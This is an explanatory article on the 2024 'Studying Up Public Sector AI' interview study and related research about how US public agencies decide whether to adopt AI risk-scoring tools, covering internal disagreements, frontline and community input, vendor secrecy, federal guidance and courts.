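# How power relations shape public agencies' AI decisions: the "Studying Up" study by Anna Kawakami, Haiyi Zhu and coauthors

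## What the study asked and how it was done

Public agencies in the United States use AI tools to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, who should get scarce housing and which school a child will attend. Researchers have written a good deal about whether such tools, once in use, are biased, whether their predictions are valid, and what staff and families think of them. In *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) instead asked how agencies decide whether to create or adopt an AI tool in the first place, and how those decisions could be improved. They interviewed 16 people, most of them managers, developers or analysts, at three US agencies.

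Studying up means doing research on people and institutions that hold power, rather than on those subject to it; the anthropologist Laura Nader called for it in 1972. Kawakami and colleagues studied agency decision-makers, staff who can start, stop or shape an AI project, usually from the upper levels of the organisation. They found that these people's choices depend on relations within, above and below the agency. The relations within it are with colleagues of higher and lower rank. Those above it are with courts, the federal government and vendors, the private companies that sell or license AI tools. Those below it are with affected communities ("impacted communities" in the paper), the people about whom the tools help to make decisions. The researchers place vendors above the agency because participants who bought AI tools described the companies as having more power in negotiations.

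### A risk score in practice

Several of the tools that participants discussed produce a risk score, which is a predictive model's estimate of how likely an outcome is in a given case. The most prominent example in child welfare is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which belongs to Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. It is mentioned here to illustrate the technology and doesn't indicate which agencies took part in the 2024 study. Kawakami, Zhu and their coauthors withheld the names of all three.

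When someone reports a child to the county's hotline, a call screener gathers details about the allegation and the household and recommends whether to send an investigator. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse as the statute defines it. The county may investigate or dismiss other reports, most of which are about neglect, and since August 2016 a model has given screeners a score to help them with these. The model uses county records, such as earlier reports to child welfare and contacts with the courts and jail, to estimate the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, and it converts the estimate into a number from 1 to 20 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). It does not use race as an input. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) add in *Algorithms, Humans,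 and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the model scores every child in the household and the screener sees only the highest score.

Under the rules in force in April 2024, the screener sees a notice instead of a number in some cases. If the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16, a "high-risk protocol" notice appears and the software defaults to an investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, a low-risk notice appears and the software defaults to no investigation. Supervisors can override both defaults and, according to the county, regularly do. Investigators never see the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle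 of the range.

People in the county had to decide what the model would predict, where to set the cut-offs and who would see the result, and they have since changed some of those decisions. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that target because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. The cut-offs have changed too. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, leadership drove the policy changes, with some input from frontline staff and from the county's analysis of its own data. The 2024 study examines decisions like these, as well as the earlier decision about whether to have a score at all.

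The tool still appears to be in use. The undated web page Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it in the present tense, and a July 2026 article by Rittenhouse and colleagues treats its third version as the latest. The tool also remains contested. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) investigated it with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and HRDAG (2023) reported that both the ACLU and the US Justice Department had become concerned that it was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. The evidence on race is more favourable. Before the tool was introduced, reports involving Black children were about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving White children, and Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool narrowed this gap by about three points. Two of those three authors,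 Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, belonged to the team that built it. Even if their estimate is right, it does not address the concern about parents with disabilities.

More agencies may soon face the same choice. In its 2026 brief *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, the federal Administration for Children and Families argues that predictive models are more accurate and consistent than the manual tools most child welfare agencies rely on, and take far less work.

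### The authors and their earlier work

The 2024 study had five authors, all at Carnegie Mellon University. Anna Kawakami, the first author, conducted every interview. Amanda Coston is the second author, and Hoda Heidari, Kenneth Holstein and Haiyi Zhu are equal co-senior authors. Between them, the five work in human-computer interaction, machine learning, statistics and public policy.

Zhu's earlier studies dealt with people who had little say over the tools. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed Allegheny's call screeners and their supervisors, and found that pressure from the organisation affected how far they relied on the algorithm's score. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that the workers' decisions were less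 racially uneven than the algorithm's alone would have been. For *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) asked 21 people, 12 of them currently or formerly unhoused, about an algorithm that ranks applicants for housing. They said they felt shut out and wanted regular chances to comment on it.

In each earlier study, the people interviewed were living with choices that others had made. "Studying Up" (2024) interviewed the people who make such choices. Kawakami, Zhu and their coauthors acknowledge that the earlier work shaped their perspective.

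The National Science Foundation funded the research through grants and a graduate fellowship, and UL Research Institutes contributed through its Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence. The rest of the funding came through Carnegie Mellon, from a digital transformation centre that the consulting firm PwC sponsors and from the K&L Gates Presidential Fellowship. The authors add the usual disclaimer that their conclusions do not reflect the funders' views.

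### Recruitment, sessions and analysis

The researchers searched agency websites and news articles for state, city and county agencies with human service departments that were considering AI tools, were using them, or had used them and stopped. They found 19 and emailed people in leadership positions at each. Contacts at four agencies replied and agreed to a first conversation, and three agencies took part in the study.

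| Group | Participants | Their work | Asked about past AI decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency leaders | 6 | Directors and managers who decide for the agency or a department | Yes |
| Research and development workers | 6 | Staff who build or evaluate the agency's AI tools | Yes |
| Frontline leaders | 2 | Leaders in human service departments, closer to frontline workers than agency leaders are | No |
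| Frontline workers | 2 | Staff who deal directly with the public, as child welfare caseworkers do | No |

The study's first-hand account of how agencies decide whether to design or deploy a tool comes from twelve of the 16 participants. The other four were frontline participants who, by the authors' description, had no part in those decisions and skipped the interview questions about them. The authors sometimes use "agency decision-makers" loosely to refer to all 16.

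Each session lasted 90 minutes and combined an interview with a design activity. Kawakami began by asking about the participant's background and role. Leaders and developers then described how their agency had decided whether to design, deploy or adopt particular tools, its goals and evaluations, and where they had met difficulties. Some participants came in pairs because they thought two people would give fuller answers, or because they wanted a colleague to experience an outside research study. The pairing helps explain why 16 people produced only 16 hours of recordings. It may also have made some agency employees less candid. In the housing study, Kuo and colleagues kept every session one-to-one because they expected people to speak less openly in front of others.

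For the design activity, Kawakami shared an online whiteboard and asked participants to imagine what should guide future decisions about AI tools. Their ideas were recorded on virtual sticky notes, and follow-up questions connected the ideas to past events. The activity brought out information that the interviews had missed. When an agency did not involve the community in designing its tools, participants seldom mentioned the obstacles to doing so, because the interview questions were about current practice. When they imagined a better process, they called for more community involvement and then explained what prevented it. However, participants expected some of these obstacles but had not yet encountered them. This limitation applies mostly to the findings about affected communities.

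Two researchers coded the transcripts using reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers attach short labels, or codes, to passages and interpret the patterns they see among them. Kawakami coded every interview. Where another author had sat in, that author coded it too, and the two settled disagreements through discussion. This produced 506 distinct codes, which the team grouped by similarity into 52 themes, then 17, and finally three: relations within, above and below the agency. The three-part scheme therefore came out of the sorting, at least formally, though another team might well have grouped the same material differently. These counts describe how the researchers organised what they heard. They don't indicate how many participants held a particular view, and a theme can be based largely on what one or two articulate people said.

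### What the sample can show

Interviews with 16 people can show that a certain kind of pressure exists and how it works on those who feel it, but not how common it is across American agencies, and the authors don't claim otherwise. Three agencies out of 19 is a small group, and it is self-selected because it includes only those willing to let outsiders ask questions.

The team asked each agency for people in the same occupations, but the agency contacts determined who took part and how many. Only one agency's contact supplied frontline staff, and these were people who had piloted AI tools or had already discussed them with developers and leaders. This limitation matters more in a study of power than in most interview studies, because contacts recruited from the leadership decided which frontline staff the researchers would hear from. When the authors contrast what frontline workers think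 with what their managers believe they think, the workers' views come from a few people at one agency.

Everyone in the sample worked for an agency. It included no vendors, attorneys or federal officials, and nobody took part as a member of an affected community. The findings on vendors and courts therefore reflect how agency staff experience them, and a vendor might describe the same contract quite differently. Kawakami and colleagues recognise this limitation and call for later work to check their observations against those of frontline workers, affected communities and legal experts.

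They also acknowledge that participants may have held things back. To reduce this risk, they promised anonymity, made every question optional and let people withdraw remarks afterwards. They identify participants only by the four groups in the table and do not say which participant worked at which agency. This makes it easier for employees to criticise their employer, but it does little for accountability, an institution's duty to explain its decisions to others who can judge them and impose consequences. Readers also mostly cannot tell whether two complaints came from the same office. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2023) presented a draft with the same 16 participants, *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, in the autumn of 2023, so the interviews are now several years old.

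Kawakami, Zhu and their coauthors expect their findings to apply better to similar agencies in the United States than to agencies abroad, where rules and norms differ. Based on informal conversations with other agency leaders and on earlier research, they judge that the three agencies they studied were relatively advanced in their thinking about AI and its responsible use. If so, agencies run into the difficulties in the study even when they are trying to do well, and others may face similar ones. This is persuasive for shortages of money, staff and outside contacts, which a less prepared agency is unlikely to escape. It is less persuasive for disagreements among an agency's own developers and leaders over what AI is good for, because a less prepared agency may have no developers.

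## How frontline workers and affected communities are heard

### Disagreement among leaders and developers

Leaders within an agency can disagree about AI, though news coverage often portrays the agency as a single body pressing ahead with it. Several leaders and developers told Kawakami and colleagues that one of their hardest tasks was winning over other leaders in the same agency, because one senior sceptic could stop a project. A manager of AI developers said their agency had built a tool that produced risk scores to help staff screen reports of child maltreatment, but never deployed it because a director objected. Child services had once dealt with the family of the director, who was from a minority group and had been a teenage parent. The director assumed the algorithm would not have helped them. The manager believed it would have, by rating the family as extremely low risk.

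The study gives only the manager's side of this dispute. Even if the manager was right about the score in this case, the director may have been worried about how the tool would treat minority and teenage parents in general.

Most participants wanted their agencies to use more AI, and many leaders thought that objections to predictive tools as such were poorly founded. One developer, RD02, disagreed. RD02 had watched colleagues build several tools and had asked for years whom the tools were meant to benefit. In RD02's experience, agencies chose outcomes that mattered to them, such as federal targets, over ones that mattered to the people they served. RD02 said colleagues were tired of hearing this. The objection is about which outcome a tool predicts, which developers choose early, so making the tool more accurate does not answer it.

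Developers sometimes try to restrain their leaders, too. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the same interview project, describes a leadership team that wanted a model to find fraud where nobody yet suspected any. The developers tried to talk them out of it because they expected the model to flag many innocent people and produce more referrals than the agency could investigate.

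### How leaders explained workers' doubts

Participants said doubts like RD02's were uncommon among leaders and developers but widespread among frontline workers. Leaders and developers attributed the workers' doubts to fear that a tool would replace them, or to poor technical knowledge and an exaggerated idea of machine learning picked up from popular media.

If frontline workers distrust AI because they misunderstand it, explaining it should help, and agencies did a lot of explaining to "convince" staff of its value. One leader stressed that predictive tools would free up staff sooner. A developer hoped to reduce distrust by applying measures of accuracy and fairness to human decisions, to show workers that their own judgement was also a kind of algorithm. Another developer complained that workers still feared being replaced, however often the agency told them they wouldn't be. Leaders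 and developers seem to have taken this fear as further misunderstanding, though its persistence might have suggested that their explanation for the distrust was wrong or incomplete.

The frontline workers whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had other worries, which a lesson in machine learning would not resolve. One who had piloted a new tool pointed out that it would be only as good as its data, and that someone would have to make sure staff entered the data consistently. Agencies differ in what they record, so a statewide model may depend on details that some of them do not routinely collect, and collecting those details falls to frontline workers. The same worker had heard people say that using the tool only meant pushing a button, and thought those people did not understand the job.

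Agencies also consulted workers late. At a couple of agencies, developers asked frontline leaders during development whether the variables with the most weight in a model made sense. Frontline workers usually came in later, to pilot the tool, after others had already decided what the model would predict and whether staff could use their own discretion. Even the pilots produced little criticism, which an agency could easily mistake for approval. One worker said that colleagues ran the tool without really evaluating it. They may have been afraid of insulting the developers, short of time or unsure what feedback the developers wanted.

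It is harder to tell whether leaders misread their own staff, because the frontline participants all came from one agency, which the authors do not identify. The developer who complained about the fear of replacement may never have met the worker who complained about data entry. Leaders were also describing whole workforces, while the workers in the study already knew the tools and so were probably less likely than their colleagues to have mistaken ideas about AI. Both accounts could be accurate. The interviews do show that these workers had practical objections, which leaders and developers rarely mentioned when they explained resistance.

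Another case in the study gives the objections some support. A developer at a different agency recalled a researcher's warning that a new tool would add to frontline workers' load. Colleagues suggested introducing it alongside software that would fill in case details automatically, but the development team could not make this change because it did not control the data-entry system.

Workers may also doubt a tool because it helps with the wrong part of their job. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency, and some of its staff were coauthors. The agency was concerned that caseworkers stayed involved with some families for too long, so the team tested whether language models could use caseworkers' notes to track families' progress towards agreed goals. The models could signal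 progress and departures from the plan, but they failed to detect developments that take social work judgement to recognise, which is where practitioners would have wanted help. The main model, Llama 3.1, is far behind current ones, so some of these failures may no longer occur.

### Obstacles to involving communities

Some staff wanted affected communities to help shape AI tools. One of them, RD02, argued that without people "closest to the problem", researchers would keep fine-tuning algorithms and miss the underlying problem. Others agreed but did not know whom to contact, how much time to ask for or how to pay people. A manager responsible for deploying new tools said sessions would have to take place in the evening or at weekends, because holding them during office hours would exclude people. Some participants planned to ask their agency's equity office for advice.

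An equity office may not be enough to hold a city to its equity goals. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Data and Technology for Equitable Public Administration*, interviewed 36 employees in ten departments of one large US city between summer 2021 and winter 2022. The city had set up an equity office after a community coalition documented racial disparities in health, income and quality of life, but a lack of formal roles and responsibilities still weakened accountability for the city's equity goals.

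Participants in the 2024 study also worried about differences in power and knowledge between staff and community members. One leader had seen people with no technical background sit through meetings with no idea what the others were discussing. RD02 had seen well-meaning analysts fail to hear or understand what local people were telling them. A colleague, RD07, expected the work to be harder emotionally for community members than for staff, and did not want the agency to be "mining people for their opinions". RD07 wanted communities to drive some decisions about predictive models, but said that for a government agency this "still feels a little foreign".

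In one exception, an outside research committee commented on the ethics of tools that an agency had built in-house. The committee included parent advocates and people with experience of foster care. Kawakami and colleagues do not report whether it could stop a tool or whether its comments ever changed one.

### Remedies and the Situate AI Guidebook

As remedies, Kawakami and colleagues propose forms of participatory AI and ways to get agencies to adopt it. They want researchers to publish case studies showing how it benefits things leaders care about, such as public perception and staff satisfaction. They think agencies would use more of the many suitable methods that already exist if those methods were easier to find. They also recommend training for leaders and managers, since existing guidance concentrates on training frontline workers to use the tools. Leaders would learn to interpret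 workers' concerns, make it safe to raise them and recognise participation that is only for show.

Kawakami and her coauthors also want changes to the toolkits that developers use to work through ethical questions. Most of these toolkits deal with technical tasks, and the authors want more help with social and political ones, such as learning the history of a place or noticing when a "stakeholder" is only standing in for the people whom a system affects. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), an earlier study of AI ethics toolkits, makes similar recommendations and adds that toolkits could help practitioners press their leaders for time and resources, which might be useful to someone in RD02's position.

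The same five researchers made a toolkit of this kind, the Situate AI Guidebook, and presented it in 2024 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. It gives agency staff questions and a procedure for deciding whether a proposed AI tool should go ahead at all. Between November 2022 and June 2023, 32 people helped design it: seven agency leaders, seven developers, analysts or researchers, seven frontline decision-makers and 11 community advocates. They came mostly from four agencies and three advocacy groups. The agencies could supply only a few frontline staff, so the team also recruited others, including social work students with field experience.

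Participants first suggested questions that an agency should discuss. To avoid copying, they saw and commented on earlier participants' suggestions only afterwards. The researchers merged and reworded the questions between sessions, and later participants reviewed the whole list and a draft procedure. This produced 132 questions: 52 on the tool's goals and intended use, 38 on society and law, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on how the agency would maintain and govern the tool. For one question, staff imagine that the tool works perfectly and consider what problems this would create elsewhere in the system. Another is about the biases the agency itself brings to the decision.

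To use the guidebook, an agency appoints a facilitator, who chooses the topics and invites people to a workshop. The group discusses some of the questions, and the facilitator notes any disagreements. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it and the main arguments against it. The agency publishes the report and takes comments at public meetings and online. Kawakami and colleagues required the group to reach consensus, but dropped the rule when participants called it impractical.

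This procedure would involve frontline workers before anyone has built a model, as those interviewed wanted, but it would not remove the difference in rank. One worker suggested making attendance compulsory, because busy staff and people with marginalised identities might miss a voluntary meeting. The same worker thought some colleagues would speak more freely if they could first meet on their own and write down their concerns.

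Communities gain less from the procedure. It allows for community members at some workshops, but the authors acknowledge that the current version is not designed to support conversations with people outside the agency. The advocates who helped write it wanted to take part in the workshops. They also wanted agencies to pay community members and tell them afterwards what had come of their advice, which one advocate said agencies had historically failed to do.

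The four agencies planned to try the guidebook in pilots. In December 2025, the project's web page, *Situate AI Guidebook* by Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), still offered only Version 1, described as a work in progress. The page reported no pilots, and there appears to be no public evidence that an agency has used the guidebook to make a decision.

### Participation without consequence

Training, case studies and better toolkits can help an agency that is willing to act on what it hears, but *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) argues that willingness is not enough. The paper calls the problem the "legibility trap", after the political theorist James Scott's account of how states simplify complicated lives into categories that officials can administer. An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it keeps records such as attendance figures, meeting counts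 and coded feedback. It chooses the categories for these records before it consults anyone. A question about data security fits them easily, but a demand that the agency not use the system at all does not, so it tends to go unrecorded. Even if everyone acts in good faith, the agency can then truthfully report that it consulted the community and deploy the system largely unchanged.

The two researchers tested the idea on 22 documents, eight about the Allegheny Family Screening Tool and seven each about police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland. They both coded every document, recording whose voices appeared, how the text described people's contributions and what was missing compared with other sources.

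In Allegheny, Pandey and Saxena trace the exclusion of families back to procurement. A 2019 county document describes community engagement as a priority and reports six meetings about the project. An evaluation's list of "external stakeholders" includes service providers, advocacy groups, foundations, a family court judge and the department's own staff. None of the documents lists affected families as participants or discusses the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children. Pandey and Saxena cite a 2019 study in which affected families raised this objection. Two of the tool's builders, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, coauthored that study, so they had reason to know of the objection.

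Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Residents organised against it, and in September 2020 the activist Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. A councilmember answered that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council turned a charge of racial injustice into one preference to weigh against another. However, their source for the meeting is a local broadcaster's report, not the council's minutes, so it is weak evidence of what the official record left out or of everything that councilmembers said in reply.

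Oakland did better because residents had won legal powers before the police proposed any particular purchase. The city created a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016 after a campaign against a surveillance centre. Under a later ordinance, the city council may approve surveillance technology only after it has considered the commission's recommendation and found that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil rights are protected. Pandey and Saxena attribute the improvement to four conditions: an existing legal power of refusal, an oversight body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly reporting. Unlike Allegheny County, which reported having consulted people, Oakland's council could not lawfully approve a purchase without consultation.

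The escape was only partial, since the commission only gives advice and the council has the final vote. The commission's nine members were volunteers with no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had withheld documents the commission had requested.

The comparison makes a good case that legal power matters, but it does not show that participation always fails without it. It covers only three cases, two of them in policing, where conflict with residents may be sharper than in housing or education. The theory is also hard to test, because Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's success to special conditions and treat its failures as the same trap in a new place. They say they would be proved wrong by a case in which a well-designed participatory method gave a community real accountability over a deployed public AI system without outside legal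 authority. They found none in the literature they reviewed. The foster care committee might be worth investigating as a possible example, but too little is known about its influence to tell whether it qualifies.

The Situate AI Guidebook partly avoids this trap by prompting discussion of whether a tool should exist and leaving room in its report for dissent and for a recommendation against building the tool. But the agency chooses the facilitator and can ignore the recommendation. Kawakami and colleagues note that the United States does not require agencies to document such early discussions, and that responsible use of the guidebook may need outside pressure. Pandey and Saxena want that pressure to come from laws requiring agencies to justify their systems, publish demands not to deploy them and pass a yearly review to keep using them. They also want governments to fund independent review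 by communities.

By 2021, 25 US jurisdictions had passed some version of the surveillance law that Oakland adopted. A coalition of 30 organisations in San Diego also won an ordinance on police surveillance technology, according to *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025), a report for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank. These laws do not show that communities have gained similar powers over risk scores in social services.

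Unions can give workers power that does not depend on their employer's goodwill. Pandey and Saxena point out that early participatory design in Scandinavia relied on unions for this reason. Shorey argues that new technology produces new kinds of errors and heavier workloads when government workers have little control over it. In Indiana, for example, a state programme replaced caseworker interviews with online forms and a call centre. Denials of benefits rose by half, and the remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes. Shorey's evidence is a collection of such cases, with no comparison group of agencies where workers had more control, so it cannot show how much a stronger say would have helped.

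Shorey found the most substantial support for workers in Pennsylvania. In 2025 the governor's office issued an executive order on AI, announced in partnership with SEIU, the union that represents state benefits and social services workers. The order commits the state to prioritising employees' input and experience. In July 2025 Shorey expected it to lead to a joint group that would evaluate AI from the workers' perspective, but did not say the group would be able to block a tool.

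## How vendors, federal guidance and courts constrain agencies

An agency needs to know how an AI tool works to answer workers' or residents' questions about it. If the agency bought the tool, the vendor may refuse to explain how it works.

### The road-scoring case

One city agency in the study by Kawakami and colleagues had bought an AI tool that assesses the condition of roads and gives them risk scores. A city council member noticed that the scores were steering investment towards some of the city's wealthiest neighbourhoods. Those areas may simply have had worse roads, the vendor may have had better data about them, or the model may have weighted something correlated with wealth. When the city asked for an explanation, the vendor said it could not share the information because it was proprietary.

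The leader who told this story, L05, was in charge of modernising the region's technology and learned from it to word contracts carefully. A procurement contract sets out what the vendor must deliver and disclose, and a city that wants more after signing has little basis for demanding it. Participants said it was hard to know what to ask for before the tool existed. In this case, the city would have had to foresee needing to know what raised a road's score.

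Better foresight would have helped only partly. Participants feared that a company would refuse strict terms and sell to a less demanding customer instead. L05 said companies had told them "point blank that it is not profitable to be ethical". A city may therefore have little leverage even before it signs, when its position is strongest but it knows least about the tool.

Under older contracts, the city had bought software as a service, which the vendor runs and updates remotely. Participants said companies often added AI features in these updates without telling the city or the people using the software. Staff who don't know that a feature relies on AI are poorly prepared to notice when it fails. One participant was compiling a record of where the city's departments used AI. Participants also feared becoming dependent on a single vendor, because the city could gradually lose its understanding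 of how its own services worked and be unable to replace the vendor.

Participants suggested several remedies. One wanted vendors to be wholly or partly liable for lawsuits over their tools, which would give companies a financial reason to look for harm. But vendors could refuse that term too if each city had to negotiate it alone. Others wanted agencies to rate or certify the vendors they had worked with, and one was interested in digital test beds for trying out tools.

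All of this evidence comes from one city agency, and every attributed quotation about vendors or federal guidance is from L05. The road case is also slightly uncertain because Kawakami and her coauthors write that "someone in the department" noticed the pattern, while L05 credits the council member.

### What other cities report

A larger study of procurement makes it less likely that L05's city was unusual. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, most of them in technology roles, between December 2023 and June 2024. They also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. The cities covered all four census regions, but large cities were overrepresented, and the team found the seven through professional contacts. The two studies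 are not fully independent, because Hoda Heidari is an author of both. L05's city could also be one of the seven, since both studies keep their cities anonymous.

Five of the seven cities had no capacity to build their own AI. Employees described difficulties with contracts much like L05's. A city had to sign a contract before it could use a paywalled system, and three employees regretted the terms of particular contracts after harms came to light. In one city, staff who were struggling to reach a vendor found that their contract allowed only five support calls.

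Vendors often cited intellectual property when they refused to answer questions. They withheld models and training data. Some declined to say whether they would train models on the city's data, or how accuracy differed between demographic groups, which a city could need to know to find out whether a tool treated some residents worse than others.

Johnson and colleagues also heard that AI was arriving under existing contracts. Some vendors would not let cities opt out of new features. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but other cities struggled to switch off AI features in software their offices depended on. One employee believed their city had never bought any AI, while colleagues said it had. The record that L05's city was compiling would address this kind of confusion.

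The larger study also qualifies L05's account by showing that cities often have no contract to word carefully. In a full competitive purchase, a city publishes its requirements, staff score the vendors' proposals and the city negotiates with the winner. But employees can usually skip this process for anything below a certain price by using a government purchasing card, and the same exemption may cover free and donated tools. A city can also adopt a contract that another government has already negotiated. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities through such routes, although 19 interviews cannot establish a proportion.

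Price thresholds for scrutiny work badly for AI because even free tools can be risky. A procurement director explained that the thresholds exist to direct scrutiny to the riskiest purchases, which are assumed to be the expensive ones. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that lacked a proper system of consent for collecting data and might have passed residents' information to the company. Cities can choose to close this gap, as one of the seven did by sending even donated tools through a central review and requiring a contract for them.

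Some cities had more power over vendors than L05 described. Rebecca (a pseudonym) was an IT director in a city whose council had adopted a policy requiring an AI review before any purchase. One vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Under the policy, that was not an acceptable answer, so she turned the product down. Reviewers in other cities had no authority to do this, and purchases often went ahead even when vendors had failed to meet the city's standards. A city's power over vendors therefore depends partly on who inside the city can refuse a purchase. Separating relations within the agency from those above it tends to hide this link. Refusal is most useful before a city buys, however, and L05's city already had its tool.

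One cooperative vendor disclosed the limitations of its autonomous drones, and the city changed its rules to prohibit using them where they were inaccurate. Like Kawakami and her coauthors, Johnson and colleagues heard only from buyers, so their finding that many vendors refuse to cooperate does not include the vendors' account.

Even full disclosure might not have settled the question about the roads. A privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for statistics such as R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for, but did not know what counted as a good value. In another city, the vendor of a gunshot detection system provided no evaluation after deployment and no advice on how to do one, so staff devised their own measures. L05's city could similarly have inspected a sample of roads and compared the results with the scores. This would have shown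 whether the scores were wrong, but not why, and would have required staff with the time and skill.

### Federal standards and the missing auditors

L05 looked to the federal government for influence that a single city lacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released its framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Its use is voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Participants in L05's city said the framework had shaped what they chose to evaluate before deploying a tool. L05 also thought federal backing could change how companies behave, because companies had aligned their practices with NIST's cybersecurity standards. That precedent is encouraging, but it comes from another field, and L05 gave no example of a vendor changing its AI practices because of the AI framework.

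Cities had trouble following such guidance because it called for staff they did not have. L05 found many AI guidelines "very aspirational and not very realistic for municipal government". L05 gave the example of an algorithmic auditor, someone in local government who would check whether AI tools met certain standards. Many cities have no such post, and L05 pointed out that the standards did not exist yet either. The privacy specialist who could not interpret R-squared had faced both problems, since her department lacked the expertise to judge the figure and nobody had set a threshold for it.

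L05 also doubted that companies would follow voluntary guidance if it cost them money, and wanted federal requirements instead. If these covered every sale, vendors could not avoid them by finding a less demanding customer, as they can with the requirements in city contracts.

### The 2024 proposals

Kawakami and colleagues focus on the shortage of resources. They want a channel for local agencies to tell the federal government which guidelines they cannot follow and, ideally, to request money or other resources to follow them. They also propose a federal technology unit, similar to the US Digital Service, that would work with local agencies and try out standards with them. They want government to fund research on using participatory methods in real agencies, and they propose a national repository of case studies of agencies that have done so.

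These measures would do more to address the lack of an auditor than the problem with the road scores. None of them would require a vendor to explain its product. The repository is also narrower than participants had asked for. They wanted to share their experiences with vendors, and a collection of case studies on participation would not warn a city about a particular company.

Local governments have themselves built part of what participants wanted. The GovAI Coalition, a network that began in San José and launched publicly in March 2024 with more than 150 member agencies, publishes a factsheet on which vendors disclose, among other things, what data they used to train a system and how they tested it. The coalition also offers contract terms that require vendors to fix failures and let governments audit performance. Both documents are voluntary. Most of the cities in the study by Johnson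 and colleagues planned to adopt only the parts that mattered most to them, and neither document helps when an employee buys a tool on a purchasing card.

### Federal and local rules since 2025

The US Digital Service no longer exists in the form Kawakami and her coauthors had in mind. In January 2025 President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service, after the Department of Government Efficiency, and moved it out of the White House budget office. *DOGE* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the service kept the task of modernising federal software, but that some of its staff were also to help cut the federal workforce, regulations and spending. A temporary organisation within the service ended on 4 July 2026. The president's order did not close the service itself, and the White House's April 2026 budget proposal sought $35 million for it, according to E&E News.

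The White House has also created a National Design Studio to modernise government websites. Its work is narrower than the old Digital Service's, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026). Neither body has the task that the 2024 study proposed of helping local agencies work out which AI standards they could meet. The original service would also have needed a wider remit to do this, since its purpose was to improve the federal government's own technology.

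NIST has kept its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) but is revising it. According to a notice on the web edition, the White House directed the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The council member's concern about the roads was one of equity. Depending on how NIST carries out the instruction, the new version may give a city less support for raising such a concern with a vendor. NIST is still adding to the framework, and in April 2026 it published a concept note for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure. NIST's main AI page, *Super intelligence*, still listed the framework by name after an update on 30 September 2026.

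In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a memo requiring federal agencies to assess the impact of AI systems that affect people's rights or safety before buying them. It did not bind cities, but several employees in the study by Johnson and colleagues drew on it for their own plans. The Trump administration revoked the memo in 2025, and in April of that year the Office of Management and Budget gave federal agencies new instructions on buying AI.

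The current administration is unlikely to issue the federal requirements that L05 hoped for. In September 2026 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

The strongest local measure that Johnson and colleagues describe is the council policy in Rebecca's city, which makes disclosure a condition of sale. A vendor can still withhold information if it is willing to lose the sale. Cities with surveillance ordinances already had procedures for reviewing the technologies those laws cover. The interviews ended in June 2024, when the cities' AI rules were in their first year, so some cities or states may since have passed laws that require vendors to disclose more.

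### Risk scores in court

Agencies that build their own tools avoid secretive vendors, but they worry about what courts will do with the results. One frontline worker in the 2024 study had piloted a tool to help decide whether children placed away from home could return to their families. The worker's colleagues predicted that an attorney would use a favourable risk score to argue for sending the children home, even if caseworkers knew of current drug use or violence in the household. The attorney could present the score as the agency's evidence against its own caseworker, because it came from the agency's tool.

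Kawakami and colleagues report no case in which this prediction came true. At least one agency added text to its tools explaining what a score does and does not indicate, but participants admitted that they had little control over how attorneys would use the scores. The fear could also affect decisions that never reach court. A caseworker who expects to have to justify departing from a score may find it safer to follow it, even when the tool is officially advisory.

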